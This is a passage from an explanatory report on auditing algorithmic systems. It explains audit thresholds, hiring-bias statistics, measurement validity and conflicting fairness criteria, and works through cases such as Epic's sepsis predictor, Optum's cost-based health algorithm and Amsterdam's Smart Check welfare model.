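A measurement becomes an audit finding only when it is compared with a threshold, which has to come from a law, a standard, a promise or somebody's judgement. If the evaluator counts 14 demeaning phrases in 10,000 outputs, for example, the threshold determines whether that is too many. The full sequence is therefore norm, concept, indicator, threshold and verdict. The table shows these steps for the hospital tool, with invented figures.

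| Norm | Concept | Indicator | Threshold | Evidence and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named doctor has the duty and power to withdraw the tool | Letter of appointment; minutes of monthly safety reviews | Appointment in force all year, with 12 reviews | 11 reviews: not met |
| Accountability | Patients can get an answer and a remedy after a mistake | Share of complaints that get a reasoned reply within 30 days; the complaints panel's powers | At least 95%, and the panel can order changes | 39 replies to 40 complaints, but the panel can only advise: not met |
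| Trustworthiness | Staff can rely on an "urgent" flag as far as the maker claims | Share of flags that specialists confirm, on this hospital's scans | At least 75%, the maker's own figure | 200 of 240 (83%): met |
| Safety | The tool rarely misses an urgent scan | Share of urgent scans that it fails to flag | 95% confidence that the share is below 1% | No misses in 200 urgent scans: not met |

The safety verdict is "not met" even though the tool missed none of the 200 urgent scans, because a tool that misses 1.5% of urgent scans would still get through 200 without a miss about one time in twenty. To meet the threshold, the tool would need to get through about 300 in a row without a miss. A good report would explain that "not met" means nobody has shown the tool to be safe enough, not that anyone has shown it to be dangerous.

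The accountability verdict depends on whether the criterion covers the panel's powers. If it had covered only the speed of replies, the hospital would have passed easily, even though its patients had no way to get anything changed.

Lam and colleagues similarly derived 14 criteria from New York City's hiring law. Eight deal with the numerical comparison between groups, which is all the law explicitly requires. Three governance criteria require the company to have someone accountable for the risk of bias, define that person's duties clearly, and show that the person carried them out before the audit. A sub-criterion requires this person to have some influence over changes to the product. The last three criteria require the company to have assessed the tool's risks.

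Most of the governance criteria test responsibility as this report uses the term, although Lam and colleagues use the word "accountable". They add these criteria because they don't think an auditor can rely on a company's numbers without knowing how carefully the company produced them. This is sensible, but it means the auditors decided part of what the law's audit should contain, and two firms auditing under the same law could reasonably choose different criteria.

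Lam and colleagues also cite an international assurance standard under which suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. For example, the speed of replies is a reliable and understandable criterion, but a badly incomplete test of accountability.

### A hiring example

Numerical criteria also leave room for choice. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and a screening tool selects 60 of the men (30%) and 21 of the women (21%). An auditor wants to know whether the tool puts women at a disadvantage.

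One possible criterion is the four-fifths rule, from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group whether or not the employer intended it. The calculation is simple:

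impact ratio = 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

The tool fails, because 0.70 is below 0.80. The employer could still defend it by showing that the procedure is related to the job.

Another criterion is statistical significance. Luck will produce some gap between men and women even if a tool treats them alike, and a two-proportion test estimates whether luck is a plausible explanation for the gap in the data. The tool selected 81 of the 300 applicants, or 27%. The test compares the gap of nine percentage points with the typical size of a chance gap when the overall rate is 27%:

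z = (0.30 − 0.21) ÷ √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.66

An auditor using the usual 5% standard calls a gap significant only if z is at least 1.96. Here z is 1.66, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. The tool therefore passes this test.

With more applicants the results change, as the table shows.

| Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | 5% significance test |
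|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 men, 100 women | 30% and 21% | 0.70 | 1.66 | Fails | Passes |
| 2,000 men, 1,000 women | 30% and 21% | 0.70 | 5.23 | Fails | Fails |
| 20,000 men, 10,000 women | 30% and 27% | 0.90 | 5.40 | Passes | Fails |

The ratio measures how large the gap is, and the significance test checks whether chance could easily explain it. Both can mislead when there are few applicants. If the tool had selected three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. Even a tool that gave everyone a 27% chance of selection would put women below four-fifths of the men's rate about one time in seven. The significance test can miss a real difference. If the tool's true selection rates were 30% and 21%, a test with 300 applicants would miss the difference about six times in ten.

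The *Uniform Guidelines* partly address this by letting agencies discount a large gap that is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and act on a smaller one that is statistically significant and matters in practice. In the first case in the table, the fairest conclusion is probably that the gap is worrying but the sample is too small to settle the matter. An auditor who must answer "pass" or "fail" can't report that unless the criterion allows in advance for an inconclusive result.

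The auditor also has to decide what counts as being selected. Lam and colleagues require a company to justify which outcome it treats as favourable, because people may get interviews at a different rate than they get jobs.

The four-fifths rule has now lost most of its legal basis. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the *Uniform Guidelines* rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The Justice Department objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and said that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring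 Regulations* (2026).

In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) approved a final rule rescinding the Uniform Guidelines on employee selection, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) reports that the 2–1 vote covered the four-fifths rule, but that liability under Title VII for unequal outcomes remains. The National Law Review had earlier noted the EEOC's statement that its action wouldn't affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

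Auditors can still calculate the ratio, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the EEOC. But one of Lam and colleagues' 14 criteria requires significance calculations that satisfy the *Uniform Guidelines*, so anyone using it will need to explain why a rescinded document should still set the standard. The dispute is also about what discrimination means. Selection rates are direct evidence of discrimination if it means unequal outcomes, but only indirect evidence if it means intending to treat people differently.

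### Does the number measure the right thing?

Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper about tests of how well people use AI, stresses that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. For example, the same selection rates can accurately record what happened to 300 applicants but be poor evidence of how the tool will treat the next 3,000.

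The paper describes breaking such an interpretation into steps that each need support. For the hiring tool, an auditor would have to show that the rates are correct, that they would hold for similar applicants, that they reflect what happens in real hiring, and that they justify a decision about the employer. Checking the arithmetic supports only the first step.

A common fault is that a measurement leaves out part of the concept it is meant to measure. Lam and colleagues imagine a hiring tool that splits its list of candidates into pages, with recruiters mostly contacting people on the first page. If the impact ratio counts everyone on the list as selected, it could look fine even if the women are on page four. A measurement can also pick up something irrelevant. On a test of skill in using AI, a candidate could score well just by copying the AI's answer.

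Wallach and colleagues recommend seven kinds of check, which they illustrate with their measure of demeaning text:

- Face validity: does the measure look reasonable? A colleague might notice that the patterns don't include common slurs.
- Content validity: does it cover the important parts of the concept, and do the instruments match the definition? In the authors' own industry work, the list of patterns had left out calling disabled people "inspirational".
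- Convergent validity: does it agree with other good measures of the same concept?
- Discriminant validity: does it differ from measures of other concepts? If it rises and falls exactly with general hostility, it may be measuring hostility.
- Hypothesis validity: does it confirm what people already know, for example that demeaning text is a common cause of complaints?
- Predictive validity: does it predict related things that it doesn't itself count, such as whether the user's question mentioned one of the groups?
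- Consequential validity: what happens when people use it? A filter that relies on the measure might block disabled users who want help writing about their own lives.

Wallach and colleagues say there is no definitive answer to how many of these checks make a measure valid enough, but that the standard of evidence should be higher when the stakes are higher. They also want evaluators to check again whenever they use an instrument in a new setting.

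Existing tests of AI often don't clearly define what they measure. Two popular benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a general idea of a stereotype, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counted as one. Scores on some tests of mathematical reasoning varied with how often particular numbers appeared in the model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. Even a concrete-sounding term like "copying" needs a definition. An auditor checking whether a model repeats its training data has to decide whether 30 matching tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough or 50 are needed, and whether a translation counts.

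Later work suggests that these problems are widespread. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and responded with a checklist for designing better benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and argues that measurement faults compound when the evaluation is itself automated and has several stages. It also cites earlier research showing that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than what they are said to measure.

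*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) is the most critical, calling many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". For auditors, that is probably too harsh as a general judgment. A benchmark that measures "intelligence" poorly may still show whether a new version of a product answers the same tax questions worse than the old one. The problem arises when an auditor relies on a benchmark's name to decide that a system meets a norm.

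Wallach and colleagues argue that AI now affects too many people for rough tests to be sufficient. They are responding to engineers who think their procedure is unnecessary, and who say that current evaluations "kind of work" and that comparing a measure with a set of human labels is enough to validate it. They reply that agreement with labels is one narrow kind of evidence, since the labels may be wrong too. This reply is convincing, but it's less clear that the whole procedure is worth the effort for every system. Their position paper argues from examples, so it doesn't show that auditors who follow the procedure reach better verdicts. They admit that adopting it would take a lot of work, and that better measurements won't necessarily lead to better systems.

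### Fairness criteria that can't all be met

Two valid criteria can conflict. Suppose a benefits agency uses a tool to flag claims that may contain errors, and the tool checks 1,000 claims from each of two groups, A and B. The base rate, meaning the share of claims that contain an error, is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the tool catches 75% of the claims with errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. Judged by these error rates, it treats the groups equally.

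In group A, the tool flags 300 claims with errors and 60 correct ones, so 83% of its flags are right. In group B, it flags 150 claims with errors and 80 correct ones, so 65% of its flags are right. A flagged claim in group B is therefore about twice as likely to be correct as one in group A. The tool also flags 36% of group A and 23% of group B, so it fails a third possible criterion, that it should flag both groups equally often.

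Adjusting the tool would replace one disparity with another. To be right about 83% of its flags in group B and still catch 150 errors, the tool could wrongly flag only 30 of the 800 correct claims, or 3.75%. Honest claimants in group A would then face a 10% risk of a wrongful flag, more than two and a half times the risk in group B.

This follows from the definitions, whatever the quality of the software. Let b be a group's base rate, t the share of errors that the tool catches, v the share of flags that are right and f the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags. Then:

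f = t × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v

If t and v are the same for both groups but the base rate b differs, f must also differ, unless the tool never wrongly flags anyone or never catches an error. Real tools wrongly flag some people and catch some errors, so an auditor can't require t, v and f to all be equal across groups when base rates differ.

The base rates are measurements too, so they need checking. If the agency has investigated group A more thoroughly, it will have found more errors there, and some of the apparent difference between the groups will come from how it investigated them.

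So an auditor can't test for "fairness" without saying which kind. Nonnecke makes the same point about bias, noting that NIST has identified more than 50 types and that reducing one may make another appear. For the benefits tool, the choice depends partly on what happens after a claim is flagged. If the agency stops payments immediately, wrongful flags do serious harm, which is a strong reason to equalise the risk of them between the two groups. If a flag only prompts a clerk to take a second look, it may matter more that flags are equally reliable for both groups. Neither choice is neutral, and the agency should have to defend its choice in public.

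### Can ethics be scored?

Fairness alone has incompatible measures, so scoring ethics as a whole seems hopeless. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that such a score is impossible. A benchmark needs questions with right answers to compare responses against. Some researchers have tried to use moral dilemmas, such as whether a driverless car should kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. But philosophers design dilemmas to have no agreed right answer, so a machine's response can't be scored as right or wrong.

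Public opinion is another possible source of answers. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked people around the world which accident victims a self-driving car should spare, for example the young or the old. LaCroix and Luccioni object that the results show only what people say they would do, which doesn't establish what a machine ought to do. A high score on a test based on these results would mean that the car's choices match the average player's. They add that companies have a commercial reason to prefer a car that always protects its passenger, who is the customer.

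Their deeper argument comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are. A benchmark for ethics assumes that there are moral facts and that we can know them. Philosophers disagree about both, so engineers can't take either for granted. Even if there are moral facts, a deployed system will eventually encounter rare situations that the test didn't include.

These arguments work well against a single ethics score. They are weaker against audits, because an auditor only needs to determine whether a system meets a stated norm, not what is morally right. Judges likewise apply laws without first settling metaethics. The argument from rare situations applies to audits, but just as much to tests of brakes or medicines. It is a reason to limit what an audit claims and to keep monitoring a system after release, but it doesn't make the test results meaningless.

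LaCroix and Luccioni suggest talking about values instead of ethics, because values always belong to someone, so people can ask whose values a system reflects. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues describe an audit method called Z-Inspection that starts from values and builds on the EU expert group's guidelines. Its users identify the people a system affects and what those people value, then work through realistic situations to find ethical, technical and legal problems. One team applied it to software that recognises cardiac arrests in emergency calls. But Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues concede that the method still depends on turning values into metrics, so it still faces the difficulties of measurement.

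However, it can make the choices visible. *Familiar methods* suggests that designers publish a statement of what an algorithm is supposed to do, so that an auditor can judge whether it did. The hospital, for instance, could state that it wants to miss fewer than one urgent scan in a hundred, and that it accepts one false alarm for every three correct flags because missing an urgent scan is much worse. An auditor could then check who made that decision, whether they consulted patients, whether they wrote down their reasons before seeing the results, and whether the tool stays within the limits.

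Even an excellent procedure would not prove that the hospital chose the right limits, because it could still settle on a level of risk that many patients would reject. But those patients would at least know what the limit was and which doctor to raise their objections with.

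## How does an auditor tell whether a system achieves its purpose or does harm?

The hospital's scan-reading tool could stay within every limit the hospital set and still leave patients no better off. Specialists may already have spotted urgent scans quickly, or the tool may raise so many flags that staff stop looking at them. An auditor therefore has to compare the system with its intended purpose (what the organisation says it is for) and look for adverse effects (changes for the worse that the system causes, intended or not).

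Mökander separates two questions that a company can ask about its own system: "did we build the system right?" and "did we build the right system?" The first question applies to the job seeker whose file contained someone else's alleged crime. That system was built badly, and the employer and the company that held the data would also have preferred a correct file. The second question applies to Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that collected billions of photographs from social media without the users' consent. People objected to the product's existence, so better matching would not have resolved their complaint. A legal settlement later barred Clearview from selling its technology to private companies in the United States.

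An audit needs to ask both whether a system is well built and whether its goal is a good one. An auditor who asks only the first question accepts the builder's goal without examining it, while asking only the second may lead to approving a worthy product that doesn't work. The answers also affect the remedy, because a company can repair a badly built system but may have to redesign or withdraw one that should never have been built.

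### Functionality, code and impact audits

Mittelstadt (2016), in *Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems*, described three ways to examine the software that decides which news, posts and advertisements each person sees:

- Functionality audit: the auditor learns how the system reaches its decisions, well enough to explain them and to predict what it will do with new inputs.
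- Code audit: the auditor reads the program itself.
- Impact audit: the auditor investigates what effects the system's outputs have, how severe they are and how common.

Suppose an online shop charges customers different prices. Customers could discover this through a simple impact audit, by sharing the prices they saw and when they saw them. But this audit wouldn't show why the prices differ. A functionality audit might find that the shop charges more to people whose past purchases suggest they are rich. A code audit could find a pricing rule written into the code, but not a bias that comes from the data. Large programs by many authors are also often too tangled to audit by reading the code.

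Mittelstadt found that most auditing work concentrated on impact, because companies keep their systems secret and the rules that software learns from data can be impossible for people to understand. But impact is hard for a system's users to see. A person whose news feed leaves something out has no way to notice, unlike a driver whose car won't start. An auditor who finds few complaints about such a system has therefore learned very little about whether it does harm.

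### Does the product work at all?

Mittelstadt uses "functionality" to mean how a system reaches its decisions. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, use it for the more basic question of whether the product works. They argue that lawmakers, critics and auditors usually assume it does and go straight to questions of fairness, explanation or misuse. In hiring audits, one of their examples, auditors check selection rates against the four-fifths rule but rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product. A tool that chose people at random would be useless, but given enough applicants it would pass the four-fifths rule.

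To challenge the assumption, Raji and colleagues took a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, which journalists had helped to compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology, and sorted the failures into four groups:

- Impossible tasks: researchers announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face, although nothing in a face could reveal it.
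- Engineering failures: the team behind Idaho's formula for disability assistance had to discard two-thirds of its records because of errors, and built the formula on the rest.
- Failures after deployment: Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face-recognition searches.
- Communication failures: the start-up ScaleFactor advertised AI that could replace accountants, while dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

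The cases show that AI products fail in many ways, but not how often, because a list of incidents leaves out products that caused no trouble. The paper's doubts about what language models can do quickly became outdated. Its main argument has held up better, because a capable model doesn't guarantee a working product. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applies the argument to general-purpose AI, which people use for everything from programming to medical questions. Tests that represent all these uses are difficult to design, and some faults appear only in real use.

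Raji and colleagues think that a product that doesn't work is easy to judge, because it has no benefits to weigh against its harms. The law is also simpler to apply, because American consumer-protection law already forbids misleading claims about products, and a court can ask whether a hiring tool predicts anything before it asks whether the tool discriminates. This argument is convincing for software that is supposed to detect criminality from a person's face. But most products work to some degree, for some people, compared with some alternative, so an auditor has to measure how well they work.

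### A sepsis predictor that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health record software, built a model to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before anyone independent evaluated it.

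*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared a sepsis prediction model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
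| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the hospital stays it flagged were false alarms. Its AUC, a common summary of accuracy, was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

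The model looked even worse when compared with ordinary care. Only 183 of the patients whose sepsis it detected had not received antibiotics in time, so it flagged about 38 hospital stays for every patient whom doctors might have treated sooner because of it. Doctors and nurses could not easily notice this, because they see alerts one patient at a time.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the findings. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but said that the two sides defined sepsis differently and that Epic's definition, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to patients. This dispute about construct validity mattered all the more because the model used antibiotics as an input,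 so its score could rise after a doctor had already recognised the infection.

Evaluations of the same model elsewhere sometimes produced different results from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better on every measure at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

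Even at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the AUC was highest, four in five of the visits the sepsis model flagged were false alarms when the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases. Fewer than 2% of visits there involved sepsis, so even a low error rate among the other visits produced more false alarms than true ones. An auditor who reported only the AUC of 0.92 would have hidden the number of false alarms from the nurses who had to answer them.

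By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing well

Epic's first model did badly at a task that nearly everyone wanted done. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that did its task well but still caused harm. Hospitals and insurers used it to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll the others who scored above the 55th percentile.

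The researchers had the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, far more data than outsiders can usually get. They found that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost, not how ill the patient would be. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The scores therefore understated Black patients' need for care relative to White patients'. The researchers estimated that removing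 the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm never used race as an input, so an auditor who checked only for that would have found nothing wrong. Leaving race out can even make things worse. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a disease-risk model that underestimated Black participants' risk when race was left out; adding race made it more accurate.

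Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Working with the researchers, it then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which cut the bias by 84%. New York's regulators told Optum, the company behind the algorithm, to stop using it or produce evidence against the study, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Milliman (2020), which sells similar models, found no bias by the study's definition in two of them, though it was testing its own products. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presented a method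 that found the problem with cost using the records of only 1,024 patients. All of this work used records of past patients, so it doesn't show how many more sick people got a nurse.

### How to measure effects on people

An auditor who says that a system caused an effect is making a claim about what would have happened without the system. Nobody can observe that, so the auditor has to estimate it, whatever the method.

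The simplest method is to compare the system with the process it replaced or was meant to improve. Wong, Otles and colleagues did this when they checked which patients doctors had already treated. Such a comparison can show that a system adds little, but it can't show whether staff would act on the extra warnings.

Before-and-after data reflect how staff react to the system, but also everything else that changed at the same time. Suppose 12% of a hospital's sepsis patients die in the year before it installs a sepsis predictor and 10% in the year after. If the rate at a similar hospital without the predictor falls from 12% to 10.5% over the same period, three-quarters of the improvement probably has other causes. The remaining half a percentage point could be due to the predictor, luck or some difference between the hospitals.

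A new system can also change the records that auditors use to judge it. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered certain tests and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance.

A randomised roll-out gives the best evidence about cause, as randomly assigned names did in the résumé experiment. The hospital switches the system on for randomly chosen wards or patients and compares them with the rest. Hospitals have tested a sepsis warning system this way, measuring how soon emergency department patients got antibiotics.

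Deaths are much harder to study. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the four health systems died in hospital. A trial would need roughly 13,500 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9%, but the four systems together recorded only 7,401 cases. Randomising whole wards would require even more patients. This helps explain why auditors often settle for measures such as time to treatment, which matter less than death rates but are easier to change.

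Some effects of an AI system take years and pass through several steps. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) imagine an algorithm that awards scholarships. A single parent who wins one could work fewer hours, study more, get better grades and so get into law school. Kusner and Loftus recommend drawing a causal model, which is a diagram of what affects what, and using it to estimate how a change to the algorithm would affect each later step. The estimates depend on the diagram being correct, and the data alone usually can't show whether it is, because several diagrams can fit the same data.

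Interviews with affected people and staff can reveal harms that no database records and help explain how they came about. Birhane and colleagues describe an audit of child-welfare algorithms in which researchers held workshops with affected families and the staff who worked with them. But interviewing a few dozen people can't establish how common a harm is, and they may blame the software for a decision that an official would have made anyway.

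An auditor can also study the institution around the system. In Idaho, people lost disability assistance because of a bad formula, and appeals should have caught the mistakes. Raji and colleagues quote an account in which the officials hearing those appeals felt that questioning the result was beyond their authority and expertise. Such evidence helps an auditor trace how a spreadsheet error led to cuts in people's care, but the auditor also needs payment records to count the people affected.

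Each method has different gaps, so *Auditing recommender systems*, published by the think tank interface, advises auditors of online platforms to develop several measurements for each risk, from tests of the code to surveys of users, and then choose the best.

### Who decides which effects are adverse?

In 2014 the BBC found that some foreign students in Britain had paid other people to sit their English tests. The testing company, ETS, ran voice-recognition software on the recordings and classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, started cancelling visas without first getting an expert opinion on the evidence. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If that rate is the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, then between about 340 and 10,000 tests were wrongly classed as invalid. About 12,500 people appealed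 against immigration decisions, and 3,600 won.

The worst error for an official whose job is to catch cheats is to miss one, but for an honest student it is a false accusation. The students who risked losing their visas did not choose the method used to detect cheating.

The health-risk algorithm involved a similar choice. *Introducing the Team Card* points out that somebody had to decide whether the algorithm should reduce spending or widen access to care. Predicting cost is a reasonable way to reduce spending but a poor way to widen access. An auditor who accepted the manufacturer's aim could have approved the algorithm.

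Mittelstadt draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences. Taken literally, this would let people who cheat block any test for cheating. Kusner and Loftus make the more practical suggestion that a rotating panel of people from different disciplines and affected groups investigate what algorithms do. A panel can still leave people out, and its members may disagree, but it is more likely than the system's builder to think of harms that the builder doesn't suffer.

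An auditor's verdict can depend on whom the auditor asks. According to research that Raji and colleagues cite, officials in Columbus, Ohio, celebrated a self-driving shuttle scheme as a success, but in Linden, a poorer neighbourhood, residents without a bank card or a data plan couldn't use the apps they needed to travel. An auditor who surveyed only passengers would have missed these residents.

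## What is examined in design, in development and in operation?

What an auditor can find depends on whether they examine a system during design, development or operation. While the Columbus shuttle scheme was still being designed and was easy to change, an auditor could have asked which residents lacked a bank card or a data plan. Other faults appear only once people start using a system.

| | Design | Development | Operation |
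|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should anyone build this, for this purpose and with this legal authority? | Did the team build what the design called for, and is it good enough to launch? | What does the system do to people, and is it still the one that managers approved? |
| Evidence to request | Statement of purpose, legal advice, impact assessment, notes of meetings with affected groups, rejected alternatives | Sources of the data, training records, all test results including bad ones, the name and reasons of whoever signed it off | Logs, overrides, complaints, incident reports, list of updates, supplier contracts |
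| Possible tests | Measure the errors of the existing process; compare simpler alternatives; work through imagined cases | Run the model on data kept back from training; compare groups; try to make it fail | Recheck a random sample of live cases; look for drift; recalculate some results by hand |
| What stays invisible | The errors of a model that doesn't exist yet | How staff and the public will react; whether future cases will resemble the test data | Mistakes in cases nobody rechecks; people who gave up applying |

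Staff override a system when they reject its recommendation. Few overrides may mean that the system is usually right, or that staff have stopped checking it. Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, often because the people or conditions it deals with no longer resemble those in its training data.

### Smart Check, from plan to pilot

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that might contain errors, and gave journalists its code and documents. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the journalists' analysis. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

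The city began the design in 2019. Caseworkers were already deciding which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city set aims specific enough to test the project against. It wanted a model that would flag fewer people, be right about a larger share of them and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

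Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that represents welfare recipients, did not. It persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city carried on. The council could ask questions and discuss the answers, but it could not impose sanctions, which Kun's definition of accountability also includes. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, suggested using the technology instead to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

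In development, the team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not nationality or gender. The team then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows how the first model treated people with and without Dutch nationality.

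| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen the second measure because unnecessary investigations do harm, and it wanted each group to bear an equal share of that harm. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged for investigation. By the third measure, which covers only applicants with nothing to investigate, the gap was 70%. By the last measure, Dutch applicants were worse off. The city's choice was defensible, but it made the first model look less unequal than the third measure would have.

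The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task. Their errors followed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data so that Western applicants with faulty applications and non-Western applicants with sound ones counted for more, and the rest counted for less. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. An auditor who stopped at this stage would probably have approved the model. But the reweighting had widened another gap, between full-time parents and other applicants, and the city had not checked how the model treated parents.

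In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. The model's entry in the public Algorithm Register cited the bias analysis and listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had but was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

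The training data probably explains part of the poor performance. More than half of the past cases in it deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 30% of the others. If half of all applications deserve investigation, 30% of the model's flags are wrong. If only 7% do, 85% of the same model's flags are wrong. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone.

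The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be due to chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The published accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human also reviewed each application, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers. If the model had replaced them, the city could no longer separate a change in the model's behaviour from a change in who was applying.

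The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

### An internal audit before launch

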